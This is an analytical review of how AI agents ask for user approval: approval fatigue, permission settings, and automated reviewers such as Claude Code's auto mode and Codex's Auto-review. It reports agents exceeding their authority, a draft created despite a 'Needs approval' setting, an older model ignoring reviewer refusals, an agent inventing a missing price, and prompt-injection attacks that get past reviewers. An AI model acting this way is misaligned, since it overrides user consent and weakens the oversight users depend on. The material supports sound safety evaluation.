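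Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on most decisions. This is worrying for external actions, since an agent that ignores the audience may treat a shared note like a private one. But the finding is based on only 12 pairs, drawn from three families of scenarios.

### Models ask less when they act

Pochampally then turned 48 of the paired scenarios into tasks. The models had to decide what to do with simulated tools, rather than evaluate a proposed action, and could ask the user a question at any time. Every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most, asked in 47.5% of judgements but 4.2% of tasks.

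The two tests differed in several ways, including the answer format and whether the instructions mentioned permission, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a model that answers carefully about hypothetical actions will be as careful when it has tools.

The drop also supports using a separate judge such as Magentic-UI's, which evaluates a specific proposed action while another model does the work, though Pochampally didn't test this. A judge's decisions could also depend on how the question is put. In the benchmark, switching between equivalent versions of the same question changed how often a model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points.

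Written rules helped much more. Three of the models scored between 97.3% and 100% when Pochampally gave them cases in which an explicit policy determined the right answer. All six errors were unnecessary questions. The models also decided correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from simulated retail customer service. A rule such as "ask before emailing anyone outside acme.com" should therefore work better than "ask before risky actions", which leaves the model to decide what is risky.

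Even an imperfect habit of asking may be useful. Pochampally also summarises AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. The agents tested exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first. The agents that asked may have been more careful in general, so this doesn't prove that asking helped.

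### Five commercial agents and 21 proposals

Users can't see most confirmation policies, so they depend on settings such as "Needs approval" to work as labeled. Michael and Roesner tested whether they do in late May and early June 2026 by setting up Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT's chat and agent modes with new accounts. They gave each agent a few permissions where it offered any, assigned it tasks, changed the settings and tried again.

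All the agents studied except ChatGPT's agent mode asked the user for approval at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way for users to approve actions in advance. Codex let users turn on an automated reviewer, but only for all the tools in a session at once.

Claude behaved less predictably. It created an email draft without asking, even though the permission to create drafts was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that the request included a note that no approval was required. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

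The draft did little harm, since it reached nobody, and a user who asks for a draft has arguably approved it already. But the user had chosen a setting that was supposed to make the agent ask first. According to Michael and Roesner, the only way to rule out this behaviour was to remove the agent's access to the tool. They suspect that a language model was deciding whether to ask, although they couldn't inspect Claude's internal rules. A fixed rule in the harness would have triggered the question, however obvious the answer seemed.

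Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 systems, most of them from research papers published between 2024 and 2026, that let permissions vary from user to user. Only three of these systems rely on the user to decide as the agent works. Six let users write rules in ordinary language, and five write the rules themselves, based on the user's request or other context. Given the request "move my trip to Thursday", a system of that last kind might allow only calendar changes and one email to the client. This would save the traveller several questions, but if the system guessed wrongly, the traveller might not find out until the email had been sent.

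Twelve of the 21 systems enforce their rules without leaving the decision to a language model, which makes them harder to manipulate through planted text. Eleven state their rules in a formal language that software can check. No system has both features and requires little effort from the user. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others learn from the user's answers but offer no way to undo what they have learned, so someone who approved one email to a client might be unable to stop the agent from treating that approval as a lasting preference.

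## Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which describe the work Claude intends to do. In an earlier article, Anthropic put the approval rate for prompts at 93% and warned of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people aren't reading. If 98% of the tickets that the traveller's assistant proposes are right, a traveller who reads every request and never makes a mistake will approve 98% of them. The refusal rate depends on how often the agent proposes something the user doesn't want and how often the user notices. Claude Code's users would refuse 3% of prompts if 3% of the actions were unwanted and they caught them all, or if 20% were unwanted and they caught 15% of those.

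Plans probably also give users more to disagree with, because each plan contains many choices. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes. So the 39% doesn't prove that people read plans 13 times as carefully as prompts, though it does show that Claude Code's users don't approve everything they're shown.

### Turning the prompts off

The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. (A shell command is a typed instruction that can do almost anything on a computer.) According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Among all users, 62% had bypassed permission prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive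 sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the file contains, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not know what they were approving.

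Some developers admit that they don't always read requests carefully before approving them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if they can recognise those requests at a glance.

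People seem to review actions that reach outside systems less carefully than other actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. Developers were most likely to approve access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review, and 36% often did so, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%).

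Knowing about the risks didn't help either. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much and how long people had used agents.

### Fatigue or trust?

Approval fatigue long predates AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. A 2012 study found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. A 2010 study found that people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. A 2013 study of browser warnings was more encouraging, finding that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design.

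It's hard to tell fatigue from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

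Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation, because they expect a reviewer with well-founded trust to approve more but inspect just as closely. This isn't very convincing, since it makes sense to check a reliable source less, and better code gives reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the agents' code improved.

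### One dangerous command per session

Measuring how often people catch bad actions requires knowing which actions are bad, so Anthropic planted them in a coding study. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

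The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reported figures imply the following overlap:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed the same.

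Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the study to explain why Claude Code would stop asking users by default. Its article includes none of the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers also had less reason to care than real users do. They weren't working on their own projects, and someone in a test environment may reasonably assume that a command can't do much harm. But knowing they were being evaluated probably made them more careful.

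The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but it could partly be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Placing the dangerous prompt at random would have helped to rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it did so.

The 13.6% catch rate is also probably too low for ordinary use. If Claude Code's users caught only that share of the actions they didn't want, their 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of the actions they were asked about were unwanted, which seems too high. They probably catch ordinary mistakes, such as an edit to the wrong file, more often than the testers caught dangerous commands.

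### Purchases, posts and deletions

The commands in Anthropic's study concerned code, so the 13.6% figure may not apply well to emails or purchases, which most people understand better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people who don't work in software supervise an agent's everyday actions through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Of the 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

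Yan's study had 113 participants in three groups. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the unrequested ones:

| Unrequested action | Refused |
|---|---|
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 67.6% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 64.7% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 64.7% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 64.7% |
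| Read private messages | 64.7% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 11.8% |

This is far better than 13.6%, and participants took only about eight seconds per action. But they had some advantages. Every request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 requests, and seven deserved a refusal, which makes it easier to stay alert than when nearly every request is fine. The participants also weren't risking their own money or data. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might be glad that the agent called the airport.

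People who saw a conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues fell in between, refusing 45% of unsafe requests.

### The $500 ticket again

The earlier ticket example assumed that the traveller would catch every mistake, so a question that took $1 of their time prevented an expected loss of $10. The measured catch rates change the answer considerably:

| Catch rate | Loss prevented | Net benefit of asking |
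|---|---|---|
| 100%, as first assumed | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| 59.6%, Yan's participants | $5.96 | $4.96 |
| 17%, Anthropic's testers early in a session | $1.70 | $0.70 |
| 13.6%, Anthropic's testers overall | $1.36 | $0.36 |
| 5%, Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | $0.50 | −$0.50 |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking is worthwhile only if the assistant is less than about 98.5% sure of the ticket. At a catch rate of 5%, the assistant has to be less than 96% sure. A traveller is probably better at spotting a wrong date than a tester is at spotting a dangerous command, so the second row seems more accurate for a single, clear question about a ticket.

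The $1 cost of asking may also be too high. If the traveller's time is worth $36 an hour, an eight-second answer costs 8 cents, and asking is worthwhile even at a catch rate of 5%. The larger cost is that each question makes the traveller less likely to catch an error in the next one. If 50 routine prompts reduce the catch rate from 17% to 5%, the ticket question is worth $1.20 less, on top of the time spent answering them. A designer who considers each prompt separately will miss this cost and add too many prompts.

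People who refuse more bad actions may also refuse more good ones. Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action refused 5.9% of the necessary ones. If refusing the right ticket costs the traveller $100, as in the earlier example, these refusals add $5.78 to the cost of asking, which is more than the $4.96 benefit. But the traveller could usually notice the mistake and ask the assistant to try again, which would cost much less than $100.

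### Looking without noticing

Even people who look at an agent's work often fail to see that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people complete realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, hidden text in a job applicant's CV made the agent change its ranking of the candidates. In another, a travel agent inflated one company's prices to steer the user towards a competitor. Each participant did three of the nine tasks, and afterwards the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual.

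With only a general warning at the start, participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases, counting "unsure" as noticing. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. A reminder beside every response raised the share who noticed something to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the user when the output was suspicious raised it to 25%. These comparisons need some caution because the paper reports group sizes inconsistently, giving about 100 people in each of three groups in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another.

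The alerts helped most when the problem was easy to check. They raised the share of participants who noticed the problem from 9.8% to 50% for a web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel prices. A traveller would have had to look up the fares separately to discover that the agent had inflated them. Participants' confidence in their ability to spot problems made almost no difference. Some who missed the attacks trusted the agent more after seeing the warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system.

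Giving people more information can have a similar effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, the Microsoft research prototype. In the first of three small studies, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made up an estimate, and only three participants noticed.

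The researchers then designed a new display. It listed what a correct answer required, marked whether the agent had met each requirement, showed the assumptions the agent had made, and linked all of this to screenshots. Twelve people used both displays to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
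| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, out of 7, when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The check marks may have contributed to the problem, since the display could show one when the agent had wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

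Participants in both studies judged an agent's work rather than approving its next action, but the same problems could easily affect approvals. If the traveller's assistant mistakes the conference date, the request "Buy ticket for Thursday, matching conference date" will look more convincing than "Buy ticket for Thursday" alone.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced errors. They readily identified faulty code when it failed a visible check, but when the checks passed, they often missed errors and remained confident. People approving actions at a consent gate have to manage without this kind of help, because an email with the wrong date looks normal until the client replies.

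### Fewer questions about larger decisions

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual commands, which suggests that agents should ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. A plan is usually written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which they know better than the agent does. They also see it before the work starts, when it is easy to change direction. The traveller can easily see that "move the trip to Thursday, email the client and buy a new ticket" leaves out the hotel. They would probably miss the omission if they approved the steps one by one.

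When the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues intervened in an agent's work, 65% did so because it had misunderstood the task or was going the wrong way, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupted the agent more often, so some people evidently keep watching the agent after they stop approving each step.

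But asking people less often may not make their answers much better. Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. In Yan's study, a second group saw only 10 requests because a model had already allowed eight harmless actions. This group approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 requests.

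A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of these rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. This comparison is weaker because they saw only the requests that their own rules produced. Still, neither group showed any sign of reading more closely when there were fewer requests. Going from 18 requests to about 10 may have been too small a change to show a benefit that would appear with hundreds of requests.

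A sensible plan can hide a bad step. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The traveller may approve a plan to email the client before the assistant has written the email, and an instruction planted on the conference website could change what the assistant does after that approval. Approving the plan therefore can't replace a separate approval step for the email itself, when the traveller can check the recipient and the date.

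For the business trip, the assistant could ask the traveller to approve the plan, then the finished email, and then the ticket with its date and price. The traveller is in a good position to judge each of these. The assistant wouldn't need to ask about reading the calendar or moving a private entry, provided the traveller had given it access for that purpose.

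## Can an automated reviewer stand in for the user?

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review both let a second model approve or block actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, auto mode's reviewer caught dangerous commands far more often than people did, but that doesn't settle whether a model can give permission for the user.

### How auto mode handles an action

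Auto mode began as a research preview for Team customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan from Claude Code version 2.1.283 onward. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time.

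Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a fixed order for each action:

1. The harness applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow "allow" rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one covering every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.
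2. The harness lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from a few protected ones.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude looks for another approach or asks the user.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and Claude's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It removes the tools' results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. This also deprives the reviewer of some useful evidence. For example, if Claude tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether Claude found the name in a list or invented it.

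Users can also set limits in the chat, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The reviewer is supposed to block the actions a limit covers until the user lifts it, even if Claude thinks the condition has been met. But the harness doesn't store these limits as rules, so they can disappear when it shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a "deny" rule for anything that must never happen.

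After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one. If Claude is running where nobody can answer, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude carries on with the rest of the task.

### How Auto-review handles an action

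OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in late April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where most actions need no approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles requests that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. These include requests to run a command outside the sandbox, connect to a blocked network address, edit files elsewhere on the computer, open a new website or use a connected app's tool that requires approval. Turning on Auto-review only changes who answers these requests and doesn't widen the sandbox.

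The reviewer is another Codex agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain that an agent trained to finish a task may treat an approval step as an obstacle, so they gave the decision to a separate model with no task to finish. It receives a shortened record of the conversation and the exact action Codex proposes. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it also receives relevant tool results, and it can look up missing facts without changing anything. This gives it more information but also exposes it to any instructions planted in those results.

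When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives Codex a reason, and the harness instructs Codex to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. Under Auto-review, the user can approve a refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

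OpenAI has also tested whether its models respect a refusal, and found that GPT-6 Astra always did while the older GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally didn't.

### Evidence on auto mode

Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the sessions from 0 to 10 on how much harm an action did and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for it. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for harm, and deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7.

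Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic found a gap between the two modes at every severity level it tested.

These figures are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged sessions at different rates in the two modes. If they flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, for example, the overall rates of serious harm would be the same. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes work by hand, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier tasks. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that switching a user to auto mode would cut serious harm by more than half.

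Apollo Research tested the reviewer more directly. After a first round of simulated attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, including the destination checks described earlier, and Apollo tested it again. Anthropic had never seen some of the new attacks. Among those, the revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, so ordinary use should be easier.

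An earlier test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic had accepted some of these misses to avoid interrupting users. The reviewer's first step, a quick yes-or-no check, missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower check of whatever the first one flagged cut the harmless blocks to 0.4%, but let more of the unwanted actions through.

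### Trajectory Labs' prompt-injection tests

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or fraud.

| Successful attacks | No permission checks | Automated reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
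| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer can help, since about 70% fewer attacks succeeded against Sol with Auto-review on.

The comparison between the companies is less reliable. The attacks were tuned to an older Claude model rather than any of the models tested, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

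The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. Less than three weeks later, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The 720 failed attempts therefore don't show how well auto mode resists an attacker who studies it and adapts.

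### Evidence on Auto-review

Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval, according to Trębacz and colleagues. They illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer approach after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The ratio depends on the sandbox, since a tighter one would send more actions for approval.

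OpenAI tested Auto-review on a separate sample from March 2026, made up of requests to leave the sandbox that its own staff had approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer rarely interrupts work, but if the staff were approving out of habit, matching their approvals doesn't show that the reviewer made good decisions.

The tests on dangerous actions are more useful for that:

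| Simulated test | Caught by Auto-review |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible changes | 90.3% |
| Prompt injections that try to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload files | 99.3% |
| Difficult cases from MonitoringBench, a set of tests for systems that watch agents | 96.1% |

The prompt-injection figure drops to 90.2% when it includes attempts to delete or tamper with data, although OpenAI says most of the additional misses weren't serious. For MonitoringBench, OpenAI counted a session as a success if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, which is easier than refusing the right one.

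OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. The reviewer never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox, and a model hiding its aims could make a request that looked harmless.

### Effects the reviewer can't see

An automated reviewer, like a user, can't always tell from a command's wording what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in the project determines which files the command deletes, so it removes only temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another.

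Caper is a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project with no network access. A reviewer then reads a short report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Its developers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with Claude Code's auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's reviewer.

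The test used another company's model as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer in both cases, so it doesn't measure the version of auto mode that Anthropic ships. It still shows how much the missing information matters. In the researchers' own harness, the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the tasks when it didn't have the report, compared with 1% when it did.

This works for files because the harness can restore them. Caper can detect that a program is trying to send data, but it can't send the client an email as a test and then take it back. A reviewer still has to judge external actions from the request and whatever else it knows.

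Suppose the traveller only wrote "book my conference trip", and the assistant misreads the calendar and buys a ticket for Wednesday. A reviewer that doesn't receive tool results has no date to compare with the ticket, so the purchase looks harmless and appears to match the request. The traveller would have a good chance of noticing the mistake, because they know when the conference is.

### Is a model's approval consent?

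Only the user can give consent, so a model's approval isn't consent in itself. But the user may have consented already. If a developer writes "push this to my branch" and Claude proposes to do exactly that, the reviewer only has to recognise the permission. When the user has said nothing about the action, the reviewer has to predict whether they would mind.

Auto mode instructs its reviewer to treat anything Claude chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. Some actions require very specific permission. For instance, Claude may not put a customer's email address in a bug report unless the user has named both that information and its recipient.

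When Anthropic examined the actions its automated reviewer had missed, it found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) also lists the meaning of user authorisation as an open problem, especially in tasks that run for hours or days.

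Models can do much better when the permission is written down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on actions that were allowed or forbidden depending only on the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee has authority to issue it, but forbidden after a manager withdraws that authority. Two of the eight reviewers gave the right answer in all 160 test cases. The cases included an explicit policy and a record of who had authorised what, which a casual chat with an assistant rarely provides.

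The refund also shows why predicting approval can't replace authority. The employee's authority has ended, and a model's confidence that the manager would agree doesn't restore it, even though the manager might well have said yes if asked.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict consent directly. They asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations, then trained a system to predict each person's answers from that person's earlier choices and those of similar people. The system was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% of the time on its high-confidence predictions. Without any earlier choices from the person, it was right 66.9% of the time.

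The predictions are accurate enough to spare people many questions. But the system still gets about 15% of decisions wrong, and it would presumably do worse for people with unusual preferences. Participants also often gave an assistant more or less access than they should have, so a system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes.

### Can users consent to the reviewer itself?

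A user who deliberately turns on auto mode has consented to let a model make certain decisions for them, much as a manager might tell an employee to use their judgement. It would be odd to call everything the employee then does unauthorised. This is a reasonable defence of automated review, provided the user understands roughly which decisions they have handed over.

The user's consent to this delegation is weaker when auto mode is the default. Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts a session in auto mode, with a link to the documentation, but a user who ignores the notice hasn't really chosen the mode. The documentation also lists dozens of actions that the reviewer blocks by default, and Anthropic keeps adding to them, so few users can know exactly what they have delegated.

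### The case for the reviewer

An automated reviewer may protect users better than their own approvals do, even if it can't consent for them. Someone who approves a command without reading it hasn't made much of a decision. The reviewer checks the fiftieth request as thoroughly as the first, and it may be better at identifying what a shell command will do than the person who would otherwise approve it. It also gives users less reason to turn off every check.

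How much an automated reviewer helps depends on what it replaces. Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who were running Claude with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action.

### The case against it

The main objection is that users lose the chance to refuse actions that are harmless but unwanted. A reviewer might approve an email that proposes Thursday to the client, even though the traveller wanted to phone instead. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so the traveller may have fewer chances to say so.

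Users also watch less. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. An agent can take many more actions in that time, so even a reviewer with a low miss rate can let several mistakes through before anyone looks.

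The reviewer's decisions can also be hard to inspect. In most sessions, Claude Code explains a block only as "Blocked by classifier". Users can print the default rules but can't see how the model applied them. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access such defences leave open, had to test auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released the mode's source code. According to Yan, the earlier survey of commercial agents found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and opaque automated review.

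Auto-review is easier to examine because OpenAI publishes its code and default policy, and the reviewer gives a reason for each decision. But reading the policy isn't enough to predict exactly how a model will apply it. A block may not even reflect a judgement. In one set-up that Jing and colleagues tested, a small model failed to give a usable answer in about three-quarters of cases. Each failure blocked the action, so the reviewer would have looked very cautious to anyone who counted only blocks. Claude Code also blocks an action when it can't read its reviewer's answer, which is safer but makes block counts harder to interpret.

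Adding another reviewer doesn't necessarily help. When Jing and colleagues required a second model to agree with the first, the rule prevented one wrong approval but blocked 171 permitted requests.

An automated reviewer seems a good replacement for users' routine approval of technical commands, where people catch few problems and the main question is whether the command is dangerous. It is a poor replacement when the answer depends on what the user wants, on facts only the user knows, or on authority that someone has to grant. The published results for auto mode and Auto-review come from coding agents, so they offer little support for letting a reviewer approve a traveller's emails and purchases.

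### Which decisions stay with people

Both companies reserve some decisions for the user. Interactive Claude Code sessions always send the user calls covered by an "ask" rule, calls to tools whose developers have marked them as needing the user's involvement, and calls to connected services for which an organisation requires approval. Codex still sends requests to use desktop apps to the user rather than to Auto-review.

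Auto mode also protects decisions that belong to someone other than the user. By default, the reviewer blocks Claude from approving its own code changes or merging a change that no person has approved.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a company's customers depend on. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns off auto mode for this kind of work and checks each tool call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck.

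Some of Anthropic's customers don't let auto mode approve communication with other people. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer, uses auto mode for all his coding but switches it off when Claude reviews a colleague's work, so that he can read each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. A traveller could do something similar in Claude Code with an "ask" rule for the mail tool. The reviewer would handle the routine steps, but the email to the client would wait for the traveller's approval.

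## What must an approval request show, and what does a yes cover?

A user can read an approval request carefully, approve it, and still authorise something they never agreed to. The request may misdescribe the action, the action's effect may change after approval but before it runs, or an action that looks harmless by itself may combine with earlier ones to do something the user ruled out.

### When the agent writes its own description

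Many coding agents write the summary that the user reads before approving a command. If planted instructions have taken control of the agent, the summary can describe a harmless command while the agent runs a different one. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) reports that security researchers demonstrated such an attack in 2025. The companies they told considered it outside the threats their products defend against.

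Weng calls the missing safeguard Consent Integrity. It adapts a principle from digital signatures, "what you see is what you sign", which requires the document on the screen to match the one being signed. Hardware wallets, devices for approving cryptocurrency payments, follow the same principle by showing the payment on a screen that software on the user's computer can't alter.

For an agent, Consent Integrity has four conditions:

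- A trusted component outside the agent writes the description, based on the action itself and not on the agent's account of it.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it destroys anything.
- The agent can't draw over the request or answer it.
- The approval works only for the action that the user saw.

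Weng's prototype meets the last condition by computing a fingerprint of the exact action and blocking any action whose fingerprint differs. If the traveller approves an email to the client and the assistant then adds an attachment, the fingerprint changes and the approval no longer applies.

European payment rules, set out in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, already require that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the code authorising the payment work only for that amount and payee. An email needs the same protection for more fields, including the recipients, the text and the attachments.

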